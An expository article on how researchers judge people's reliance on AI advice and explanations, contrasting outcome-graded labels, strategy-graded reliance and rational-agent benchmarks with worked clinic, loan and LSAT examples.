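# Limits of rational-agent standards for judging AI explanations and reliance on AI

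## How people's use of AI advice and explanations is judged

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model gives a recommendation about a case and a person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor reads a scan alongside the model's assessment, or a judge sets bail after seeing a risk score. Often the person also sees an explanation of why the model recommended what it did. Researchers want to know whether people use the advice well. They report over-reliance when people rely on the AI too much, under-reliance when people rely on it too little, and whether an explanation helped. Each of these judgments compares what people did with what they should have done, and researchers disagree about how to determine what people should have done.

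In this literature, reliance is a behavior. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish it from trust, which is a state of mind. One can occur without the other. For example, a nurse who distrusts a triage system may still follow it on a busy night because checking takes too long.

### The standard experiment

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. In 20 of them, participants judged a case alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then gave a final answer, which could repeat the first. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell a participant who took the AI's advice from one who would have said the same thing anyway. Four papers, some of which also used the usual order, had people decide with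 the advice already in view. To study the effect of explanations, researchers show some participants only the recommendation and others the recommendation with an explanation, then compare the groups.

Accuracy, the share of final answers that were right, is the most common measure in those papers, reported by 16 of the 22. Eight papers counted how often people agreed with the AI and eight counted how often they switched to its answer, but neither count measures whether agreeing or switching was a good idea.

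Most of these experiments are modest. In 20 of the 22 papers, the participants were lay people or crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay), and seven papers used a simulated AI instead of a working model. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, looked at an older, larger set of 74 studies. They found that the typical study had a single session with about 30 cases and no practice round, and that participants were not told afterwards which of their answers were correct.

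The explanations come from a field called explainable AI, or XAI, which *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) describes as a set of methods that help people understand how an algorithm gets from its inputs to its outputs. Some models are simple enough to read directly, such as a short points formula. For the rest, developers add an explanation afterwards. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, sorts the explanations that people see while deciding into a few types:

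- A feature-attribution explanation shows which inputs pushed the prediction up or down, for instance the irregular border of a skin lesion.
- A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the case that would have changed the output: with a smoother border, the AI would have cleared this patient.
- An example-based explanation puts similar cases from the data next to the present one.

### A decision problem in numbers

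A researcher must define the *decision problem* before saying what a participant should have done. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) takes its definition from statistics and economics. A decision problem consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the payoffs, and the information about the state. The *payoff* is the score for each action in each state, which economists also call utility. A rule that assigns these scores is called a scoring rule.

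An invented clinic will serve as the example. It sees 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill and 800 are healthy. Those are the two states. The doctor has two actions, to order a biopsy or to leave the patient alone. A missed illness costs 4, a needless biopsy costs 1, and a correct decision costs nothing, so payoffs here are just costs with a minus sign. An AI has examined every patient and flags some of them as ill:

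| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the patient | 180 | 160 | 340 |
| AI clears the patient | 20 | 640 | 660 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The AI's flag is a *signal*, something the doctor sees that is correlated with the true state. The patient's age or the look of the lesion could also be signals. Dividing the four inner cells by 1,000 gives the *information structure*, the joint probability of signals and states: 18% of patients are ill and flagged, 16% healthy and flagged, 2% ill and cleared, and 64% healthy and cleared. These four numbers fully determine how informative the flag is.

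Before looking at the flag, the doctor should think a patient has a 20% chance of being ill. This is the *prior*. The probability after seeing the flag is the *posterior*, and Bayes' rule is the recipe for getting from one to the other. In words: take the probability that the signal and the state occur together, and divide it by the probability of the signal overall. For a flagged patient,

P(ill | flagged) = P(ill and flagged) / P(flagged) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 53%.

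For a cleared patient the same division is 0.02 / 0.66, or about 3%.

Many people find a 53% chance of illness after a flag too low for an AI that catches 90% of the ill. The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the flag, the odds of illness are 1 to 4. The AI flags 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, so a flag is 4.5 times as common among the ill and raises the odds to 4.5 to 4, or about 53%. Healthy people outnumber the ill four to one, so even a 20% false alarm rate produces almost as many false flags as correct ones.

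If a patient's chance of illness is p, the expected loss is 4p without a biopsy and 1 − p with one. The two are equal at p = 20%, and above that a biopsy is the better choice. Flagged patients, at 53%, are well above this threshold and cleared patients are well below it, so the doctor's best policy is to do what the AI recommends. That leads to 160 needless biopsies and 20 missed illnesses, for a total loss of 160 + 4 × 20 = 240.

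A doctor who ignores the AI has only the prior, which in this example makes the two options equally good, since a biopsy for everyone and a biopsy for nobody both cost 800. This is the *rational baseline*, the best expected payoff available without looking at the signals of the individual case. The *rational-agent benchmark* is the expected payoff of an ideal agent who knows the information structure, updates by Bayes' rule and picks the best action. With the flag as the only signal, this agent's expected cost is 240, so the AI's advice can save at most 560 in this example.

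A researcher who scored the same clinic's decisions only on accuracy would reach a very different conclusion, that the AI is barely worth having. Following the AI gets 820 of the 1,000 decisions right, and ordering no biopsies gets 800 right. The gap is small because accuracy treats a missed illness and a needless biopsy as equally bad.

### Labels for reliance

Suppose a doctor would biopsy nobody without the AI, and so disagrees with it about the 340 flagged patients. The *reliance level* is how often the doctor adopts the AI's recommendation in such disagreements. A doctor who orders 306 of the 340 biopsies has a reliance level of 90%.

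Say the doctor follows all 340 flags, and in 160 cases the biopsy finds nothing. Under *outcome-graded reliance*, relying on the AI is right if the AI proved correct and wrong if it did not, so these 160 cases count as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis likewise define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Under *strategy-graded reliance*, relying on the AI is right if the AI was expected to do better than the person, whatever happened, so all 340 biopsies count as right. Ibrahim and colleagues report a common definition of over-reliance that covers both ideas: adopting a wrong output, or delegating to a system when delegating is undesirable. The 160 cases meet the first condition but not the second.

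Researchers can also measure bad reliance by the payoff it loses. Suppose the patients' written notes, which the AI never processed, identify 34 of the 160 healthy patients whom it flagged. An ideal agent with the notes would overrule the AI for exactly those 34 and bring the total cost down to 206. A doctor who doesn't read the notes and follows every flag still has a total cost of 240. The extra cost of 34 is *reliance loss*, the payoff lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. A colleague also overrules 34 flags but picks them at random. On average, that spares 16 healthy patients a biopsy but misses 18 ill ones, which raises the total cost to 296. The colleague follows the AI as often as the ideal agent does, so the whole difference of 90 between their costs is *discrimination loss*, the payoff lost by following the AI in the wrong cases.

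The researcher may also never have seen the notes. They are then *private information*, meaning something the person knows about a case that the AI or the researcher does not. A doctor who used them perfectly would beat the researcher's benchmark of 240, but a researcher who looked only at the flags would see 34 unexplained refusals to follow good advice.

### What explanations have done for accuracy

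The choice of standard would matter less if explanations clearly improved people's decisions. On average they have done little for accuracy.

The best-known synthesis is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so the synthesis includes 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

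Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations did not significantly change either result. In the comparison with the better of the two, the average effect was −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) across 142 effect sizes from conditions with an explanation, and −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) across 228 from conditions without one. They concluded that researchers may wish to emphasize explanations less and study other things, such as how to divide the work between person and machine.

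The similar averages in that comparison could hide a benefit or a harm, because the conditions with and without explanations often come from different experiments, with different tasks and different AIs. Haag's newer synthesis addresses the question more directly. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles, all on classification tasks, and compares groups who saw AI advice with an explanation to groups who saw AI advice alone. Across 7,706 participants, the explanation added g = 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If participants' accuracy scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that would be a gain of 0.9 points.

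Even this estimate may be too high. In the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, while in the high-risk studies it was 0.28. The type of explanation made no significant difference, with estimates of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

Averages like these cover varied results, and some individual studies do report gains, including *Explainable AI improves task performance*. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier experiments, measuring the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in people's accuracy with and without it. All three explanations tested reliably improved people's decisions when the task was to spot deceptive texts, but explanations hardly helped when the task was to classify the sentiment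 of texts. The re-analysis suggests that this was because the explanations in the sentiment task contained little information about the right answer beyond what people's own judgements already captured.

So a result near zero could have several causes. The explanation may have made bad advice look sound. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that most papers find them no better for joint performance than baselines such as showing the AI's accuracy or confidence. Or perhaps the explanation contained nothing new, in which case an ideal agent would have gained nothing either and the participants did nothing wrong. Checking the explanation may also have taken more effort than the case was worth. This last possibility draws on *resource rationality*, the idea that good reasoning means making the best use of limited time, attention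 and computation.

The benefit may also lie outside the experiment. A doctor might learn something from an explanation that helps only with later patients, and a session of 30 cases without feedback is poorly suited to detecting that. Some explanations serve people other than the decision-maker, in ways that the decision-maker's accuracy score does not measure. They can support *contestability*, the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision effectively, and *accountability*, the obligation of those who decide to justify the decision to others who can impose consequences.

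Researchers disagree about how to judge people's reliance on AI. Some judge it by whether the AI turned out to be right. Others compare people's performance with a rational agent's expected payoff. A third group judges people against the best response possible given limited human time and attention. Critics of the second approach add that its benchmark is only as good as the priors, payoffs and information the researcher assumes. Others doubt that any payoff from single decisions can measure what explanations do for learning, contestability and accountability.

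## Counting reliance as wrong when the AI was wrong

Most researchers who label reliance use the outcome-graded rule, which counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, still includes accepting incorrect output in the typical definition of over-reliance. Of the 22 papers Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used this rule in its simple form and ten used a refinement Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. The other two classified the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental, which also depends on whether the answers were right.

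The practice may also spread to chatbots, whose advice often can't be checked against a known correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest counting it as over-reliance when someone relies on a chatbot and doesn't achieve the outcome they wanted. By that rule, a person who took sound career advice from a chatbot and then had bad luck would have over-relied.

### Schemmer's measures

The simple rule has a known flaw. Suppose a person's first answer is wrong, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the person keeps it. Under the simple rule this is over-reliance, although the AI changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only cases where the first answer and the AI's advice differ and one of them is right. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set out the four possible results:

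| First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes the answer | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes the answer | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance |

Two ratios summarise a participant's results. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong.

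RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect participant scores 1 on each. Researchers usually read a low RAIR as under-reliance and a low RSR as over-reliance, as *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) does.

### What the averages can show

To use these measures, a researcher needs only an answer key and two answers per case. The researcher doesn't have to decide how much each kind of mistake matters or work out what an ideal reasoner would have believed.

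Averaged over many cases, RAIR and RSR also contain information about whether people can tell good advice from bad. A participant who switches to the AI's answer in a random 30% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 0.3 and an RSR of about 0.7. One who switches in a random 80% will have about 0.8 and 0.2. The two ratios add up to about 1 for anyone who switches at random, so a sum clearly above 1 is evidence that the person can tell good advice from bad.

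Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue, before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. With an AI trained on equal numbers of each disease, average RAIR was 0.55 and average RSR 0.58, a sum of 1.13. With an AI trained mostly on dengue cases, they were 0.12 and 0.75, a sum of 0.87. Participants who saw this second AI's diagnoses were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. An overall accuracy score would not have shown these two errors separately.

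The same check is useful for explanations. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation. People followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when the AI's advice came in separate parts. However, if an AI is usually right, anything that makes people more compliant will raise this overall rate, and there was no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a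 difference well within chance.

Luck matters little in comparisons like these. If a researcher randomly assigns participants to two groups and gives both the same cases, both face the same unlucky ones, so a difference between the groups is still informative. Luck becomes a problem when researchers treat a group's level of reliance on wrong AI advice as a count of the participants' mistakes.

### Good decisions with bad labels

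Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* makes two objections to grading reliance by its outcome. First, nobody can know whether reliance was appropriate until the result is in. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment then happened to fail. Second, identical cases can receive opposite labels. Two people apply for loans with the same details, and the AI predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. A loan officer who trusted both predictions would be judged to have relied appropriately in one case and over-relied in the other, though nothing the officer could see distinguished the two applications.

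In their starkest example, a person has historically been right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI is clearly sensible, yet in the one case in 100,000 where the AI errs, following it still counts as inappropriate. Schemmer's ratios don't solve this problem, because RSR covers only cases where the AI was wrong. Someone who always follows this AI will have an RSR of 0, the worst possible score, as soon as they replace a correct first answer with one of its rare errors.

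The same problem arises with a much weaker AI, such as the one in the clinic from the previous section. The doctor there has only the AI's flag to go on, so the best policy is to follow its recommendation every time. Per 1,000 patients, this means accepting wrong advice about the 160 healthy patients the AI flags and the 20 ill patients it clears, so a perfect decision-maker gets 180 over-reliance labels. If the doctor would otherwise biopsy nobody, Schemmer's version counts only the 160 healthy patients, because the doctor and the AI agreed about the 20 ill ones. The doctor's RAIR is then 1 and the RSR is 0.

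No policy based on the flag alone can produce fewer than 180 bad labels in total. When there are only two possible answers, every wrong final answer comes from either accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice, so the total number of bad labels equals the number of errors. Like accuracy, this total gives every error the same weight, whatever is at stake.

However, a doctor can get fewer over-reliance labels by making worse decisions. The colleague who overruled 34 flags at random gets 164 over-reliance labels instead of 180, but also gets 18 under-reliance labels, one for each ill patient missed, and has a higher total loss.

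*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out the same contradiction, on a larger scale, in published experiments. People with AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have relied on it more. Yet when researchers apply the usual labels to the same data, they find that most of the lost performance comes from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people relied too much. The colleague fits both descriptions, because the cost of 296 is far below the 800 of working without the AI and above the 240 of obeying it, but over-reliance labels outnumber under-reliance labels by 164 to 18. A designer who trusted the labels would try to make the colleague more sceptical, which is the wrong direction unless the colleague also gets better at picking which flags to doubt.

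Guo and colleagues also object that the label is all-or-nothing. Following an AI that was slightly less likely to be right than the person using it is a minor lapse, and following one that was almost certainly wrong is a serious one, but each counts as one case of over-reliance.

Another of Fok and Weld's examples concerns the link between reliance and results. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them see perfectly when it is right. Each accepts the AI's answer in those cases and otherwise works alone, so their expected accuracies are

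Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

Avery and Blake both have near-perfect reliance when it is graded by outcome. Even when one of them gets the image wrong, their reliance is technically appropriate, because they rejected the AI's wrong answer and gave a different wrong answer.

The example is weaker evidence against outcome labels than it may seem. Avery and Blake use the AI equally well, and their own skill accounts for the 27-point gap. A label based on expectations would also rate them equally. The example does show that no measure of reliance can replace a measure of performance, and Fok and Weld conclude that overall performance is the better objective.

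### Grading the strategy instead

Fok and Weld's alternative is strategy-graded reliance, under which following the AI is appropriate if it was expected to do better than the person. By this standard, the doctor who follows all the AI's recommendations makes no mistakes, and the two loan applications get the same label. Some existing definitions are already close to this. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), a catalogue of AI risks from IBM, describes over-reliance as accepting a model's output when it is "likely incorrect", which one can in principle judge before the result is known.

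But likely on what information? Fok and Weld raise the question themselves and list several possible answers, which lead to different verdicts.

The simplest standard for when to rely on an AI is past performance. If the AI has a better record than the person, the person should defer to it. A clinician with a worse record than the AI would therefore follow its every recommendation. This policy can never make the pair better than its better member, because the same member always makes the decision.

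The person could also use the details of the case. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure on snowy landscapes because it can err there, though it is usually accurate. In the clinic, the relevant details are in the written notes, which identify 34 of the flagged patients as healthy. Following the flag for one of those patients is inappropriate given the notes, even though it would be appropriate judging by the AI's track record alone.

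Third, the expectation could depend on what the AI recommended. In the clinic, a "clear" is wrong about 3% of the time and a flag 47% of the time, so a doctor with a spare hour should spend it on the flagged patients. Finally, the expectation could also depend on the AI's explanation, although Fok and Weld think that knowing the explanation rarely improves on knowing the recommendation alone.

The choice matters in real experiments. Von Felten and colleagues told their participants that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. But dengue was as common as the other two diseases in the balanced set of cases, and even more common in the other set. If a participant took the instructions seriously and rejected a correct dengue diagnosis, the rejection would count as incorrect self-reliance. It was reasonable given the instructions, but may not have been given the actual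 mix of cases. Strategy-grading doesn't settle which of the two the researcher should use.

Adding more information also does not always make the standard fairer. If every case has unique details, as with written documents, an agent that had memorized the whole dataset would know each answer from the details alone. For this agent, the expected result is the actual result, so strategy-graded labels become the same as outcome-graded ones. Guo and colleagues use such an agent as an upper bound on what people could achieve, and pair it with one that sees only groups of similar cases.

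A doctor who wrongly believes that the AI is useless acts sensibly, given that belief, by ignoring it. Fok and Weld accept that a person can follow the strategy and still do badly if they misjudge their own accuracy and the AI's. A standard meant to detect misuse of AI presumably has to count that misjudgment as a fault, at least when the person could have formed a better estimate.

### Outcome bias

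Psychologists studied the habit of judging decisions by their results long before anyone applied it to AI advice. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the quality of the thinking on a scale from −3 to 3. Although the physician knew the same things in both versions, the average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

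The researchers afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven had given better ratings to decisions that turned out well. The sample was very small, at twenty students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found the same bias. The effect was large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and it was 0.64 even among people who said that outcomes should be ignored.

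Outcomes can even lead people to rank a worse decision above a better one. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a fellow student bets on drawing a red card, first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one. If the first card is black, switching decks makes sense, since the unknown deck now looks worse. If it is red, the student has a reason to stay. Switching was therefore a better decision after a loss than after a win. But participants became more willing to let the winner choose for them (13 more willing, 1 less) and less willing to let the loser do so (3 more, 12 less).

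Grading reliance by whether the AI was right makes it a rule to judge decisions by their outcomes, which Baron and Hershey treat as a bias in these experiments. They don't think outcomes are always irrelevant, though. Their participants had all the information that the decision-maker had. When a judge has less, the outcome is evidence about what the decision-maker knew, and using it can be quite reasonable.

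In many studies of experts, the expert has information that the researcher lacks. Suppose a researcher who never saw the clinic's notes labels the doctor's 34 refusals as strategy-graded under-reliance, and all 34 patients turn out to be healthy. Picking 34 flagged patients at random would have found about 16 healthy ones, so the doctor clearly knew something that the researcher's benchmark left out. The outcomes correct that mistake in the benchmark, though a single healthy patient would have been almost no evidence of it.

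### When the person could have checked

Judging reliance by whether the AI was right is also fair when the person could have found the AI's error with little effort before deciding. Fok and Weld use *verification* to mean establishing whether a proposed answer is correct, and they argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they make verification easier.

In their main example, an AI labels a maze solvable and highlights a path through it. Finding a path may take a long search, but checking one only requires tracing it with a finger. A person who accepts a path that runs through a wall has made a mistake that was visible at the time. Neither of Fok and Weld's objections is very strong here, since the person didn't need to wait for the result and the wall distinguishes the bad path from a good one. Even so, the check can only confirm the AI's answer, because a faulty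 path doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.

Whether a reader can verify an AI's answer depends on the task as well as the type of explanation. Suppose an AI answers a question about Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader can't confirm the label from that passage, because the review may criticize the film overall. A prediction about whether a defendant will be re-arrested is even harder to verify, because the answer partly depends on events that haven't happened yet.

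To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people and AI together beat both people alone and the AI alone. Among the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. In the remaining three, the pair did beat both, but people did as well with just the AI's recommendation and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, and only five did. The results are therefore stronger evidence that verification can help than that nothing else does.

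Accepting a wrong answer can usually be labelled a real failure when checking it takes little effort relative to the stakes. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. Looking up the cases would have exposed them. In the biopsy decision, a doctor with only the flag has no comparably easy check and would have to do the biopsies to find out which 160 of the 340 flagged patients are healthy.

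Even when a task's answers can be checked, judging reliance by whether the AI was right overlooks people who didn't check and were lucky. If a lawyer files a brief citing cases the lawyer hasn't read, and the cases happen to be genuine, the usual measure counts that reliance as appropriate. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording what people do to verify an answer, such as whether they click through to the sources. People who rely heavily on a system and hardly ever check it may be over-relying even when the standard measures look good.

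## The case for comparing people with a rational agent

To judge reliance by strategy, a researcher has to specify what a person should have expected from the AI and what information that expectation should be based on. Jessica Hullman, Jason Hartline, Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu and several colleagues, most of them at Northwestern University, use statistical decision theory to do this. They define the decision problem, work out what an ideal agent would do with the information participants received, and measure how far people's payoffs fall short of that agent's.

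### Why a verdict needs a best response

Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment can show people deciding badly only if there was a best decision for them to find. They test this by imagining a rational agent who takes in everything the researchers told the participants. If even this agent would have to guess, a participant who guessed differently from the researchers hasn't made an identifiable mistake.

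One of their invented examples is a study of election forecasts. Each participant gets a preferred party, sees vote-share forecasts for ten elections, and decides whether to vote in each. Voting costs nothing, and participants earn 25 cents whenever their candidate wins a simulated election. The researchers assume that a good display should make people's choices more sensitive to how close the race is, and they conclude that an animated display produces the best decisions. But their simulation ignores the participants' votes, so nothing a participant does affects the payment. Voting and staying home are therefore equally good in every race, and no display can have led to better decisions than another.

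Charging 25 cents to vote would create a best response, but not a useful one. No one who understood the simulation would vote, so the share of people who voted would mostly measure confusion about the rules. Hullman and colleagues therefore treat a best response as necessary but not sufficient for a meaningful study.

Like strategy-graded reliance, the best response depends on what people could know at the time and not on how things turned out. It also depends on the payoffs. In another invented study, people decide whether to book flights. Booking earns 50 cents if the flight leaves on time and loses a dollar if it runs late. Turning the flight down earns 80 cents if it runs late and loses 50 cents if it doesn't. If the chance of running late is p, the expected payoffs are

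Book: 0.5 − 1.5p

Turn down: 1.3p − 0.5.

Booking is better only when p is below about 36%. When p is 40%, the best response is to turn the flight down, even though it will probably leave on time. A researcher who only checked whether participants had predicted the delay correctly would mark this choice wrong six times out of ten, so Hullman and colleagues want researchers to grade decisions with the same scoring rule that determines participants' pay.

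Leaving out part of the problem may also be unfair to participants. They fill the gap with their own assumptions, so their bonuses depend partly on whether those assumptions happen to match the researchers'.

Most of the studies that Hullman and colleagues surveyed didn't give participants enough information to find the best response, but such studies can still support some conclusions. If a randomised experiment finds that people with AI advice are more accurate, the researcher can say that the advice raised accuracy, even if participants never learned how common each answer was or how heavily each mistake was penalised. But the researcher can't say that the people without advice were deciding badly. Studies that aim to describe people's decisions, not evaluate them, don't need a best response.

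When there is one, a researcher can also look for the step at which people lost payoff. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four. A doctor in the clinic from the earlier sections might

- start with the wrong idea of how common the illness is (prior loss),
- overlook the flag on a crowded screen (receiver loss),
- treat the AI's 90% detection rate as a 90% chance of illness (updating loss), or
- correctly put the chance at 53% and still not order a biopsy, although one is worthwhile from 20% upwards (optimisation loss).

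A participant who misunderstood the task could show any of these biases, so a test for one bias also tests whether people understood the instructions.

### What the ideal agent is for

Hullman and colleagues use the rational agent's expected payoff as a known point from which to measure participants' results. They don't expect participants to reason like the agent, and accept that they may use quite different strategies. They say that people commonly misinterpret the use of a rational-agent model as a sign that the researcher thinks people are rational, or nearly so. The benchmark is similar to the theoretical maximum efficiency of an engine. No real engine reaches it, but engineers need it to know how much room for improvement is left.

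In a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman says more bluntly that anyone who calls people's decisions flawed has to say what would have been optimal, and that "you're not going to do better than statistical decision theory". She has met resistance to this view and suspects that some of it comes from distrust of anything described as "rational".

The first half of that position is hard to dispute, since a shortfall can only be measured against a standard. The second half is a stronger claim and rests on results like those of the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed that anyone whose choices under uncertainty satisfy a small set of consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Hullman and colleagues accept another standard only if researchers justify it with equal rigour, and think the known alternatives rarely have comparable mathematical grounding.

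Their reply limits what the benchmark can show. If the ideal agent is only a reference point, a person's shortfall measures how much more payoff a perfect user of the information would have gained. It doesn't show that the person was careless, or that anyone with the same time and training could have done better.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo and colleagues apply this approach to reliance on AI. They treat the final decision as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's. Their ideal agent sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each is to be right in cases like this one. In the formulas below, S(a) is the payoff from using answer a, v is everything the agent sees, and E is the expected value.

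The rational baseline is the payoff from always using the same source, whichever is better on average:

R₀ = max E[S(a)]

The rational-agent benchmark is the payoff from choosing the better source case by case:

R = E[ max E[S(a) | v] ]

The benchmark at a fixed reliance level, Rγ, is the highest expected payoff for an agent who must follow the AI in a share γ of the cases where the AI and the person disagree. The agent ranks these cases by how much better it expects the AI's answer to be than the person's, then follows the AI from the top of the list until it reaches the share γ.

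Finally, B is the payoff that people actually achieved. The two losses are then

Reliance loss = (R − Rγ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rγ − B) / (R − R₀).

In the clinic, the losses were amounts of cost, but here Guo and colleagues divide losses by R − R₀, the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. The baseline is also different, because the clinic's baseline of 800 was for a doctor with no AI, whereas an agent choosing between two sources can always follow the AI without looking at the case.

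Suppose a person and an AI disagree about 100 cases. The AI has a 0.8 probability of being right in each of 60 cases, and a 0.3 probability in each of the other 40. Whenever the AI is wrong, the person is right. Each correct answer is worth one point.

Always following the AI gives 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.3 = 60 correct answers, and never following it gives 40, so the baseline is 60. An ideal agent follows the AI in the first group and the person in the second, which gives 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.7 = 76. Choosing case by case can therefore add at most 16 correct answers to the baseline.

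Now take a person who follows the AI in 70 cases chosen at random. This person can expect 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 correct answers. An ideal agent who also had to follow the AI 70 times would do so in all 60 of the cases where it is strong and in only 10 of the others, and would get 48 + 3 + 21 = 72. So

Reliance loss = (76 − 72) / 16 = 0.25

Discrimination loss = (72 − 54) / 16 = 1.125.

The losses add up to 1.375. A sum above 1 means that the person did worse than the baseline, in this case by six correct answers. Some other ways of using the same AI give different results:

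| Policy | Expected correct | Best at that reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI in the 60 cases where it is strong | 76 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the AI in all 100 cases | 60 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Follow the AI in a random 70 | 54 | 72 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| Follow the AI in a random 60 | 52 | 76 | 0 | 1.5 |

Outcome labels would again mislead a designer, since the person who follows the AI in 70 randomly chosen cases accepts wrong advice 28 times and rejects right advice 18 times. If the designer persuaded this person to follow the AI in 60 randomly chosen cases, as often as the ideal agent does, the reliance loss would disappear, but the expected score would fall from 54 to 52.

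The same example shows that people can't always recover their reliance loss by changing how often they follow the AI. The loss of 0.25 is what an agent who discriminated perfectly would gain by following the AI in 60 cases instead of 70. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, an intervention that reduces one loss will probably affect the other.

Both losses are measured in terms of payoff because a reliance level can be far from the ideal without doing harm. If the person and the AI both decided by coin toss, every reliance level from 0% to 100% would be equally good.

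### Three experiments, re-analysed

Guo and colleagues tried the method on data from three well-known experiments. It made the most practical difference for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether explanations help people and AI together do better than either alone. In the earlier studies that paper reviewed, the AI was usually far better than the people, who would have done best to leave the decision to it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore picked questions on which people and the AI were about equally good.

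In one of their tasks, people answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with 100 participants in each group. The AI got 65% of the questions right, and people alone had scored 67% in a pilot. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw a short argument, written by a member of the research team, for the AI's preferred answer, and others saw such arguments for its top two answers. A further group saw one argument when the AI was confident and two when it wasn't.

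All the groups with AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but showing arguments along with the confidence score did not significantly improve on showing the score alone. When people saw an argument for the AI's preferred answer, they did better on the questions the AI got right and worse on those it got wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

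That conclusion suggests making people more sceptical. When Guo and colleagues re-analysed the LSAT answers, they agreed that people in every group followed the AI more often than the ideal agent would have. But the resulting reliance loss was minor, because the best possible score at people's actual reliance levels was almost the same as the benchmark. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The explanations didn't significantly reduce either loss. People with the AI's help beat both the AI and people working alone, but they achieved only a small part of the possible gain over the baseline.

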